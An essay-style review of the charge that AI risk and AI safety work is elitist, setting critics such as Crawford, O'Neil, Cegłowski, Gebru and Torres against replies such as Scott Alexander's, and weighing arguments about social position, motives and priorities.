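# The Charge That AI Risk Work Is Elitist

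## What the charge of elitism means

AI risk work is research, advocacy and policy that address severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control and human extinction. Since the mid-2010s, critics have called it elitist. They argue that a privileged group worries about a catastrophe that may never come, while AI systems already hurt people with less money and power.

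Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made an early version of the charge in a New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. Warnings about machines smarter than people, from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among others, had drawn millions of dollars and prompted many conferences. Crawford called this worry a distraction from the sexism and racism in algorithms that categorise people and choose which advertisements they see. She described the loudest voices on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work) as "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an artificial predator. She wrote that "the threats are here" for people who already faced marginalisation or bias.

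### Two fields and the ideas behind them

Most AI risk work takes place in AI safety, a research field and community. Häggström (2024) writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the field is mainly concerned with the point where AI becomes broad and powerful enough to rival humanity for control. Its technical researchers look for ways to give AI systems the goals people intend, to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors, and to understand the inner workings of models that are opaque even to their makers. Many expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and see it as a step towards superintelligence.

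AI ethics deals with the social harms of AI in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers. Its researchers concentrate on harms that AI systems are already causing to identifiable people. The two fields also explain failure differently. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sketches the contrast. A safety researcher often traces a bad outcome to a wrongly specified objective, while an ethics researcher traces it to institutions that carry old inequalities into new software, and asks whose values the objective expressed.

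The definition of "existential risk" matters to the whole dispute. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies dangers by scope and intensity. The scope is personal, local or global, depending on whether the danger threatens one person, a local group or all of humankind. The intensity is "endurable" if the victims can recover and "terminal" if they cannot. Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Some people in AI ethics use the term more widely, for a threat to the existence of a particular person or community, which Bostrom's scheme would class as personal or local.

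That wider usage appears in the glossary of Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024). *Views on AI aren't binary* describes effective altruism as a community, a strand of moral philosophy and an academic field, all concerned with doing the most good with the available resources. Effective altruists provided much of the early funding for AI safety and many of the first people to work on it. Some of them are also longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Their argument has three premises: future people matter as much as people alive today, there may be far more of them, and present actions can affect how their lives go, or whether they live at all.

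AI risk work does not depend on that argument. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within a few decades has reason enough to worry about people already alive. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe as oversimplified the idea that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism, the view that the far future is *the* key priority of our time. They write that such oversimplified stories survive because the two fields avoid discussing their differences.

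### Four accusations in one word

Crawford's remarks about who speaks loudest, where the money goes and whose problems wait combine accusations that need separate evidence. "Elitist" can refer to membership (who does the work), interest (whom the work serves), priority (whose harms come first) or authority (who gets to decide).

The membership charge is the easiest to picture. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, to demand an end to the race to build more powerful AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white". One small crowd in one city is thin evidence about an international field. The description is somewhat more credible because it comes from a writer who wants the movement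 to broaden and has no obvious motive to make it look narrow.

The charge about interest is that warnings about AI are profitable and convenient for the people who make them. In September 2026 Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined calls to slow AI development down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, replied that the people who gain from the AI boom and the people who would gain from investment in AI safety are probably the same. She declined to guess whether the three men meant what they said, but argued that talk of extinction was convenient for them either way, because it came just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. Because her accusation concerns the effect of the warnings, proof that the executives were sincere would not answer it. Evidence that the warnings cost the companies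 more than they bring in would count against it. Lennard mentions that AI stocks had fallen amid the alarm, but a few days of share prices are weak evidence.

On priority, critics can point to a famous passage by Bostrom. After listing the two world wars, the AIDS epidemic, the industrial disaster at Bhopal and other calamities, he wrote that from the standpoint of humankind as a whole even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He grants that the events were tragic for the people they struck, and he warns elsewhere in the paper that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, though the line sounds monstrous out of context. He claims that none of these events much changed the total of human suffering and happiness or determined the fate of the species. But he still ranks the destruction of a single people below a threat to everyone, and critics who object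 to that ranking have understood it correctly.

Complaints about authority target the few people who control the technology or the debate over it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, see a conflict of interest when technology magnates lead public debates on ethics. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objects that the industry has set the terms on which everyone else discusses the danger.

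Ball aims this complaint at people who warn about AI risk, but it can also be aimed at people who dismiss that risk. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, warned that some of the richest men in the world may be deciding humanity's fate. Its first example was Google co-founder Larry Page, who has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist".

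Any of these accusations can be true while another is false. Suppose a few dozen astronomers, nearly all of them men from rich countries, watch the sky for asteroids large enough to end civilisation. The membership charge is true of them, but it has no bearing on whether an asteroid is coming. An impact would kill people of every class, so this narrow group's work would benefit everyone. Now suppose the observatory hires from every country and social background, but a rocket company pays the salaries and chooses which findings to publish. The membership charge is now false, but the charges about interest and authority become serious.

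The asteroid case also suggests why the authority complaint can hold even if the critics are entirely wrong about the facts. If a danger threatens everyone, then everyone has a stake in the response, which strengthens the case for giving them a say.

Critics usually want to connect the accusations about membership and priorities. Bristow and colleagues quote the linguist Emily Bender, who thinks that AI will probably not hurt elites until it has hurt everybody else. Her view can be read as a hypothesis that comfortable people fear extinction because it is the only AI disaster that would reach them. Even if she is right about how they came to hold the belief, it could still be true. But people with such a blind spot would probably underrate harms that don't affect them, which is a reason to check their ranking more carefully than usual.

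### The quarrel of 2023 and 2024

In a paper last revised in September 2024, Bristow and colleagues collected the complaints that the two fields were making about each other. They begin with an open letter from March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who also worked on AI's dangers to society protested that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

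The paper's authors write "Ethics" and "Alignment", with capitals, for the two sides as each appears in the other's caricature. ("Alignment" is the safety field's word for making AI systems do what people want.) The complaints from Ethics are the longer list:

- Alignment believes industry hype, attaches probabilities to catastrophe without evidence, and fails to explain how AI would bring extinction about.
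- Its members are mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds, who mistake their own outlook for an impartial one.
- It is elitist, in that it cares little about harms that fall mainly on minorities. Some critics add that its ideas descend from eugenics, and others that its policy advisers have conflicts of interest.
- It attracts money, students and political influence that could have gone to the study of present harms.
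- It belittles researchers in AI ethics, some of whom suffered professionally for raising concerns about algorithms.

Alignment has fewer complaints. Its members hold that Ethics rejects the possibility of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument and resorts to ridicule, such as calling large language models "spicy autocorrect". If the danger is real, they say, working only on algorithmic harms may be futile. They also resent the attacks on their integrity, which in their view lump together distinct ideas and discredit a legitimate worry by association.

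All four senses of elitism appear in the first list and none in the second. The word "elitist" appears beside the complaint about priority, while the complaint about educated white men is a separate entry. Häggström found a similar imbalance in the literature. He had expected each field to accuse the other of taking attention away from it, but calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Häggström says his own sympathies and contributions lie mostly on the safety side, so what he noticed may be somewhat skewed. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so several complaints in their catalogue can't be traced to a speaker. The catalogue also reflects the time when it was compiled, and arguments about what language models cannot do become outdated quickly.

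The three authors describe the two camps, then call the picture a caricature. Part of their argument is that the usual labels are misleading. People often call the concerns of AI ethics "near-term", though discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and call loss of control "long-term", though it might cause serious harm within a decade. Using "safety" only for extinction risks implies that a biased police algorithm does not threaten the safety of the people it flags. And longtermism is a position in moral philosophy, though people assign it to the camp that is not called "ethics".

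The other part concerns people whose views on AI fit neither stereotype, such as open-source developers, security professionals, regulators, libertarians, campaigners in poorer countries and enthusiasts for faster development. The political left and right are each divided over whether to take uncontrollable AI seriously. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is an example of a mixed position. The organisation works on current and near-future problems and takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects to the outsized attention that AGI receives. Bender rejected the two-camp story for a different reason, in a post that OODA Loop excerpted. She argued that the word "schism" implies that the two groups were once a whole, and that they never were.

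Later counts of published research only partly support the caricature. AI ethics and AI safety seem to be separated more by who works together than by what they study. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. But about half of the researchers with at least two papers had published work that matched the keywords of both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,550 papers and found that AI ethics focused on injustice and tangible harm, and AI safety on anticipating what future systems might do, but that the fields shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

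### What the two sides disagree about

Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that misunderstanding does not explain all the differences, and they name the likelihood of AI escaping human control as arguably one of the root disagreements. Häggström divides that issue into three questions: whether engineers can build a machine vastly better than people at whatever it takes to seize power, whether they could do so in the not-too-distant future, and whether such a machine would pursue goals at odds with human welfare unless somebody made sure that it did not. A sceptic who answers "no" to any one of these can reject the claim that the danger is both real and near.

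People's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe also affect how they see the charge of elitism. Unlike someone who thinks the danger is substantial, someone who puts the probability near zero has to find another explanation for why so many clever people are frightened, and privilege or self-interest is an obvious candidate. Bristow and colleagues therefore treat trust in the other side's good faith as partly a result of the disagreement about probability.

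Other factual questions are easier to investigate. They include who uses AI, whom its failures hurt, what the public fears, and whether attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms or draws more people to the whole subject.

Even if people agreed on every fact, they would still have a moral dispute. Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values in Alignment, where the aim is to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. In Ethics they find egalitarian values, on which unequal burdens are wrong in themselves, and prioritarian values, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Two people could accept the same small probability of extinction and the same count of wrongful arrests, yet divide a budget between them differently. They would have to settle how much weight to give an unborn person against a living one, and how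 much extra weight to give someone whom society already treats badly. They would also have to settle who may draw up the budget, when many of the people who know the technology best work for the companies that build it.

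## The critics' case

In October 2017 the mathematician Cathy O'Neil published *Know Thy Futurist* in Boston Review. In it she links what people fear about the future to who they are. The essay is easy to misquote because she uses the word "elitist" for people who do not worry about AI.

### Four kinds of futurist

O'Neil defines a futurist as anyone who spends serious time forming theories about society's future. She sorts futurists by whether they believe in a singularity and by how much they worry. A singularity is a moment when technology improves so fast that its nature changes. In some versions a computer becomes self-aware, and in others people merge with machines.

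| | Not worried | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes in a singularity** | The inventor Ray Kurzweil; the "Seasteaders", libertarians who want floating cities outside any government's reach; people trying to live forever | Eliezer Yudkowsky and the readers of his website LessWrong; some effective altruists; Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute; with hesitation, Elon Musk |
| **Does not** | Paid speakers and corporate futurists who promote the latest technology | O'Neil herself and other critics of the algorithms already in use |

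O'Neil is harshest on the carefree believers. She describes them as extremely rich, mostly white men who "have never been oppressed" and who therefore work on the only things that could threaten them, death and disease. She says they have an "I win" blind spot, the belief that a system that works for them must be a good system. She calls their outlook "inherently elitist, genius-obsessed, and dismissive of larger society". Kurzweil and the Seasteaders do not do AI risk work, so anyone who quotes that line against AI safety is applying it to a group O'Neil did not have in mind.

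She is gentler with the worried believers, the group that includes AI safety. She calls them "fundamentally sympathetic figures" but "woefully simplistic regarding current human problems". She credits effective altruists with enormous charitable contributions and a good starting idea, that suffering abroad counts as much as suffering nearby. In her account, they went wrong by ignoring how hard suffering is to quantify, and some ended up with calculations "besieged by powers of ten".

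Her example is a claim from the Future of Humanity Institute's website that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. That reduction is a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the lives come to 10²⁰, so the claim assumes an expected future population of about 10⁴⁰. Anyone who accepts that figure must also accept that a change of one in 10³⁰ in the odds of extinction outweighs the lives of everyone now on Earth. By that reasoning, preventing a wrongful arrest or a refused loan could never take priority. This is a serious objection to people who rely on such calculations, but AI risk work can do without them.

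O'Neil thinks the paid optimists are selling a corporate vision. Her own group, she writes, has "no money and not much influence", and consists mostly of women, gay men and people of colour. They worry about personality tests that filter out qualified job applicants and crime-risk scores that lead judges to pass longer sentences. She also accuses the industry of choosing its words conveniently. When Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, distinguished AI from mere algorithms, O'Neil objected that this excludes from the conversation the software that already sorts people.

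Near the end, O'Neil says that her four groups don't matter to the average person. She argues that automated decisions already work against that person, consistently and secretly, and that a singularity of either kind would make no difference to them. Someone stuck in "wage slavery" has no reason to care whether a superintelligent AI or "the not-so-intelligent Starbucks Scheduling System" put them there. In her view, higher insurance prices for people with low credit scores, longer prison terms for black defendants and extra police in heavily policed neighbourhoods all look like "old fashioned power to the person who is being judged".

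This is persuasive as a point about power. A worker whose shifts change without explanation can't argue with the software, and making the software cleverer would not help. But O'Neil's comparison only works for a singularity that leaves the worker alive under a new boss, and AI risk work is largely about outcomes in which the worker is dead. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied within a week, defending futurists for thinking about the future.

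O'Neil concedes that her sorting is unscientific, and she gives no survey of who belongs to which group. She announced the piece on the blog mathbabe, and a reader of her 2017 post there, *Essays*, complained that she had speculated about the motives of people who held the ideas instead of addressing the ideas' merits. The complaint is mostly fair, but she could reply that she was writing about a "political struggle" over whose picture of the future wins, and that it is reasonable to ask who benefits when money and influence are at stake.

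### The arguments of 2016

Other critics had made much of the argument a year before O'Neil's portraits. Crawford's New York Times essay provided evidence of harm. She explained that a system trained on photographs of mostly white people will have more trouble recognising everyone else. She also cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The software wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk twice as often as black defendants. Its maker kept the formulas secret, so outsiders could not explain the difference, and the judges who saw the scores could do little to understand them.

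Those figures support the charge better than any description of rich men's hobbies, because they measure a harm, with a known direction, that a white executive could easily never experience. In *There is a blind spot in AI research* (October 2016), Crawford and Calo applied Crawford's charge of distraction to researchers in particular. *How AI Fails Us* (2021), by Siddarth, Crawford, the economist Daron Acemoglu and others, argued that the dominant vision of AI, in which autonomous systems outperform people in more and more fields, tends to concentrate decision-making in "an engineering elite". That complaint is about the people who build AI, and many people in AI safety would agree with it.

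The programmer Maciej Cegłowski took on the fear itself in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk he gave in Zagreb. He lays out six premises behind Bostrom's argument:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is ordinary matter.
3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, including much smarter ones.
4. Computers can still become far smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would run at electronic speed.
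6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself, again and again.

Most of Cegłowski's objections concern the last premise and the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity that confers power as it grows. His counterexamples are Stephen Hawking, who could not have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier, and his own cleverest roommate, who used his mind to play video games. He adds that trained neural networks are opaque, and that engineers cannot keep improving them by adjusting some part, only by training them again on more data. He compares our understanding of the mind to the alchemists' understanding of matter. If he is right about that, nobody should be confident either that disaster is coming or that it isn't.

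The part of Cegłowski's talk that bears on elitism is what he calls the outside argument. If visitors in strange robes told you a UFO was on its way, you would be sensible to distrust them even if you couldn't refute them, because everything about their manner would suggest a cult. Cegłowski judges AI risk in the same way, by asking what the belief does to the people who hold it. He sees an industry "full of rich dudes who think they are Batman". He also describes "AI cosplay", in which believers start to behave like the scheming superintelligence they imagine, and gives Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, as his favourite example.

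Cegłowski says he heard a similar promise under communism, that everyday comfort would follow once the world had been fixed. He now lived in California, which had the highest poverty rate in the United States, and saw his rich industry do nothing for the poor around it. On the reasoning he criticizes, malaria, war and starving children must all wait because trillions of future beings depend on AI research. He calls this a cop-out, and quotes a warning that if everyone contemplates the infinite instead of "fixing the drains", many will die of cholera.

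Cegłowski thus goes beyond Crawford in claiming that the belief in superintelligence changes how powerful people behave and makes them worse custodians of the surveillance systems they already run. His outside argument is weaker as a guide to the truth. People with a true warning might look just as eccentric as people with a false one, so strange robes count against a claim only to the extent that people who wear them are usually wrong.

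His best comparison is also compatible with AI risk work. In 1945 the physicists at Los Alamos checked whether an atomic test could set the atmosphere on fire. He compares AI researchers who think only about superintelligence to physicists who became absorbed in that question and forgot that they were building nuclear weapons. But he calls the question legitimate, and somebody had to do the calculation. Almost a decade after the talk, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised it with approval.

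### The pause letter and TESCREAL

The pause letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Its authors included Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google. They did not welcome the citation. In a statement published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but rejected nearly everything else.

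They listed three continuing harms that the letter had not addressed: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that enrich a few firms, synthetic media is spreading and reproducing old forms of oppression, and power is concentrating in a few hands. The letter did mention disruption to the economy and democracy, but as something AI would cause and society would have to adapt to. The critics refused to adapt to the priorities of "a few privileged individuals" and to what those people choose to build.

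Their statement adds two arguments to the 2016 case. The first is that talk of catastrophe can cause harm directly. They argue that language exaggerating what the systems can do persuades people to trust the output uncritically and shifts blame from the builders to the machine. If they are right, the letter made matters worse even if it drew no attention away from other issues. The statement doesn't measure this effect, but researchers could test it, for example by giving people either a frightening or a sober description of the same chatbot and comparing how readily they accept its mistakes.

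The second addition is a proposal about who should decide. These critics agree with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not, and say the same of academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money. They want a say for migrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering AI output, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. They also want laws that force companies to disclose training data and model designs and to answer for what their products generate. Mitchell put the complaint about priority more bluntly in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Later, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Hanna and Bender urged researchers and lawmakers to focus on preventing people from using the technology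 to hurt others.

The 2023 statement called longtermism a dangerous ideology, and in 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres expanded that remark into a history in the journal First Monday. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism (DAIR, *TESCREAL*). Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, and extropians were an early branch of that movement. Cosmists look forward to expansion into space, and the rationalists are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's website.

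In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that so many organisations treat AGI as an obvious goal because of values that come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Jaiswal (2025) summarises their account of two waves of eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Later ones hoped to do so through genetic engineering and other technologies, and transhumanism grew out of this second wave. Gebru and Torres argue that the old contempt for supposedly inferior people persisted and now helps to produce AI systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the people responsible use talk of "safety" to escape accountability. They want researchers to build systems with a defined purpose, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

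Their thesis also departs from O'Neil's grouping, which separated Kurzweil from Yudkowsky because one welcomes the singularity and the other dreads it. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces AI's boosters and its doomers to common origins. On this view, people who dread AGI still treat it as the most important event in history, and their dread can become a reason to build it first, and to build it safely.

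The philosopher Alice Crary supports part of this history in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026). She notes that Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2002 he introduced the term "existential risk" for threats to humankind's potential to develop into the posthumans that transhumanists imagine. In 2003 he argued on utilitarian grounds that settling space is so valuable that reducing the risks to it should be our top moral priority.

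The history shows where some of the ideas came from, but not that people who work on AI risk today hold eugenic values or base their decisions on them. Bostrom's definition also covers extinction, which people can want to prevent without wanting to become posthuman. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. To show that their thesis applies to AI risk work, Gebru and Torres would need cases in which these beliefs changed a funder's or laboratory's decision. As it stands, their argument is more damaging to people who want to build AGI than to people who want to prevent it.

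### The charge in 2026

When Altman, Amodei and Musk joined the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, critics had a new reason to distrust the warnings. Lennard compared the executives' words with the one-sentence statement of 2023, in which researchers and company heads ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She wrote that governments have done pitifully little about pandemics and nuclear war, so ranking AI with them gives little reason to expect action on AI. She also argued that apocalypse and salvation belong to one quasi-religious story, in which humanity nears a threshold with total destruction or redemption beyond it. People who argue over which is coming have stopped talking about data centres and military AI.

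Her point about timing has some support. The New Republic's *The Data Center Backlash Is a Rare Bright Spot in American Politics* cites a Gallup survey from May in which 71% of Americans opposed new data centres for AI in their communities. In June a long-serving president of Utah's senate lost his primary over one such project. By September, the companies had good reason to want to change the subject. But the same article blames part of the backlash on the industry's habit of marketing AI as harmful to society. If frightening talk helped create the opposition, more of it was a poor way to escape that opposition. The warnings also had a more immediate trigger, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity above 10%.

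Other critics offer explanations for the warnings that are hard to reconcile. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), reads them as advertising, which implies that a technology that could destroy everyone must also deserve a huge share of society's resources. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the belief is sincere and finds it more alarming for that reason. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he does not object to progress in AI, but considers the handful of companies chasing superintelligence "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". Seymour's account requires executives who understand what investors want, while Newport's requires executives whose ideology overrides ordinary judgement. Each may be true of some executives, but the two accounts need separate evidence, since proof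 that a chief executive was sincere would weaken Seymour's case and strengthen Newport's.

In the Jacobin article *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic revives the argument that hype does direct damage. He blames overstatement of AI's abilities for its premature use in war and health care, where people unfamiliar with the technology are more likely to accept its errors. *Stochastic Parrots* raised the same worry about uncritical trust, which Marcetic applies to decisions that can kill. The argument depends on the systems being less capable than their makers claim, so its strength varies with the task and has to be reassessed for each new generation of models.

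Several writers focus on who has taken charge. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that predictions of godlike machines amplify those who want extinction to dominate the discussion, while silencing people harmed by algorithms. Its examples only partly support this. The British government did set up a taskforce on extreme risks, now part of the AI Security Institute. But the essay also mentions the European Union's AI Act, which regulates present harms and has a section on the future risks of large models, so a single law can cover both. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* complains that a small group with near-religious certainty dominates the industry's idea of safety, though it grants that existential risk deserves some attention. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) raises the issue of consent, objecting that "none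 of us asked to be in this AI race".

The charge has been most common on the political left, which is now divided over it. Some critics dismiss warnings about AI as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps the companies it attacks. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips rejects using the label to dismiss the danger, and wants to confront it with both organised labour and state regulation. Some politicians who are not obvious allies of Silicon Valley are also concerned. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called for a ban on artificial superintelligence and that Senator Bernie Sanders has taken up the scientists' warnings.

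### The argument from social position

Much of this criticism concerns motives, money or intellectual ancestry. Beneath it lies an argument that would still work if everyone in AI safety were honest, unpaid and free of any link to eugenics. None of the critics sets it out in full, but it can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's social position shapes which dangers seem vivid to them.
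2. The people who set the agenda for AI risk seldom suffer the harms that AI already causes.
3. They rank dangers partly by how vivid those dangers seem, and nothing in the way they work corrects for this.
4. So their ranking is suspect, and it probably puts present harms too low.

The claim about vividness is close to common sense. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) repeats a phrase from the historian David C. Brock, who calls fears of distant AI catastrophe "wishful worries", meaning "problems that it would be nice to have". O'Neil's rich men who fear only death and disease are another example. The claim also applies to the critics. Someone who works every day on biased sentencing software will find that harm vivid, and may underrate a danger that has no victims yet.

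Nancy Jecker, who co-wrote *AI and the falling sky*, states the claim about shelter most clearly. In UW Medicine's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, she says that most people in the technology industry have no personal need to worry that a sexist or ableist algorithm will refuse them a job or a bank loan. This is probably true of most of the people who set the agenda, but counting them by race and sex would only partly establish it. A camera may still misread a well-paid black engineer's face, and scheduling software may control a white warehouse worker's whole week. A survey of people in AI safety, its funders and the relevant government bodies would give direct evidence if it asked how often they had lost something important because of an automated decision.

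The argument depends most on the claim that shelter distorts the ranking and that nothing corrects the distortion. Without it, the other two premises describe a narrow group of people who may still have judged correctly. Most doctors who study malaria in London have never been at much risk of dying from it, and this is no reason to think they misjudge it. They can use case counts and trials to find out when their instincts are wrong. AI risk researchers have no count of past extinctions to check their estimates against, so personal impressions can influence those estimates more. That makes the critics' suspicion more reasonable here than it would be in medicine.

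The most awkward fact for the critics is in O'Neil's own essay. Effective altruists, whom she regards as blind to present suffering, gave large sums to help people in other countries whose lives were nothing like theirs. They would hardly have started there if they ranked dangers simply by what they could picture happening to themselves, so deliberate calculation seems to have corrected for their position at least once. O'Neil's remark that suffering and community good are hard to measure offers a possible answer. Deaths are fairly easy to count, but the damage from a hidden score that keeps someone poor for years is much harder to quantify, and a movement that trusts numbers could overlook it for that reason. The bias would then come from the method as well as from the comfortable lives of the people who use it.

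A proper test would compare people who have the same technical knowledge but differ in their exposure to AI's present harms. Researchers could ask machine-learning specialists who have lost a job or a loan because of faulty software to rank the dangers, and compare their answers with those of colleagues who have not. They could also brief a cross-section of the public on both kinds of danger and see whether the rankings of rich and poor participants converged. The questions would have to ask separately how likely people think a harm is and how much it matters to them, because social position could affect either. If the gap disappeared once everyone had the same information, the argument would be much weaker. If it persisted, the critics would have shown that social position matters, but not which group had the better judgement.

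The conversion of politicians such as Sanders and Ansari does not settle the matter. They come from outside the industry, which counts against the idea that only insiders find the danger vivid. But both appeal to the warnings of scientists and engineers, including, in Sanders's case, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. If the experts' ranking is skewed, politicians who rely on it will repeat the error.

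## The reply that AI risk concerns everyone

Defenders of AI risk work answer that a catastrophe would kill people of every class, so it matters little who noticed the danger first. Scott Alexander made this case against O'Neil in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. His reply is angry and sometimes unfair to her, but he identifies the biggest weakness in her argument.

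### Alexander's answer to O'Neil

Alexander mainly complains that O'Neil's Boston Review essay never tests the futurists' predictions. She mentions a "small (but positive!)" chance that machines will become self-aware, but doesn't ask how small. He reduces her reasoning to a crude inference: the first three groups contain too many privileged white men, so the fourth must be right about the future. O'Neil never states that inference, but without evidence about where the technology is going, her portraits can't show that people who fear superintelligence are mistaken.

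Alexander is most persuasive when he answers O'Neil's claim that a singularity would make no difference to the average person. He replies that one that goes badly would kill everyone, "rich and poor, old and young, black and white". His argument doesn't require readers to believe the prediction, only to accept that an ordinary life would change if it came true, which it plainly would. He makes the same point about benefits, citing the Green Revolution in farming and the drugs that fight parasites in Africa as advances that helped poor people. O'Neil could still say that a remote chance of an enormous change means nothing to someone who has just lost a job to a faulty personality test, but that is a claim about probability, and she would have to argue for it.

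Alexander misreads her in several places. Her jibe about sex-starved teenagers describes only the carefree believers, but he applies it to everyone who expects a singularity. He says she treats medical progress as something only privileged men could want, when she was contrasting what rich futurists praise in public with the immortality projects they pay for. He also explains her essay by her motives, suggesting that she cares about futurism mainly as a way to send "the right class signals". He objected to this kind of argument a few paragraphs earlier.

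He also claims that the two camps are mostly allies. He compares them to climate scientists. Some study drowned cities and others study hurricanes, but nobody thinks they are enemies. As evidence he offers the Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI, whose organisers cared mainly about superintelligence but invited leading experts on algorithmic bias. He says all the participants signed principles that called for work on both.

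One friendly conference is weak evidence, and the 2023 quarrel suggests that the goodwill did not last. The climate comparison is also inexact. Cutting emissions helps with both hurricanes and floods because the same gases cause both, but a fix for biased sentencing software may do nothing about a system that resists human control. Alexander is right that one person can consistently worry about both dangers, but it doesn't follow that work on one will help with the other.

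### Judging a belief by its origin

Alexander accuses O'Neil of the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true by how people came to hold it. A hypochondriac who has feared cancer for twenty years may one day have it. His temperament explains the fear, but he needs a scan to find out whether it is correct. Similarly, a comfortable life might explain why a programmer fears superintelligence, but superintelligence could still be dangerous.

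The origin of a belief matters more when outsiders have to take somebody's word for it. Suppose the other evidence gives a danger a 5% chance of being real, and a disinterested panel would raise the alarm 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. An alarm from this panel raises the chance to about 30%. Now suppose the panel's members are so prone to this fear that they would raise the alarm 60% of the time even if there were no danger, and still 80% of the time if there were. Their alarm raises the chance only to about 6.6%. Their bias makes the alarm much weaker evidence, but it would lower the chance below 5% only if they raised the alarm more often for false dangers than for real ones.

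Critics can reasonably use the make-up of the AI safety field to give less weight to its members' opinions, but not to refute their arguments. This distinction is hard to apply here because even a careful argument for catastrophe depends in places on personal judgements about what is plausible. If the people making those judgements have similar backgrounds, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people with different backgrounds.

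A selection effect can make this worse. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey that aims to rebut objections to AI risk, describes a filter in which people encounter the deeper arguments only if the introductory ones have already persuaded them. Those who know the arguments best will then mostly be believers, whether or not the arguments are good. The survey uses this to help explain why weak objections keep circulating. The filter also makes agreement among specialists less impressive than it looks, since many people who would have disagreed left early.

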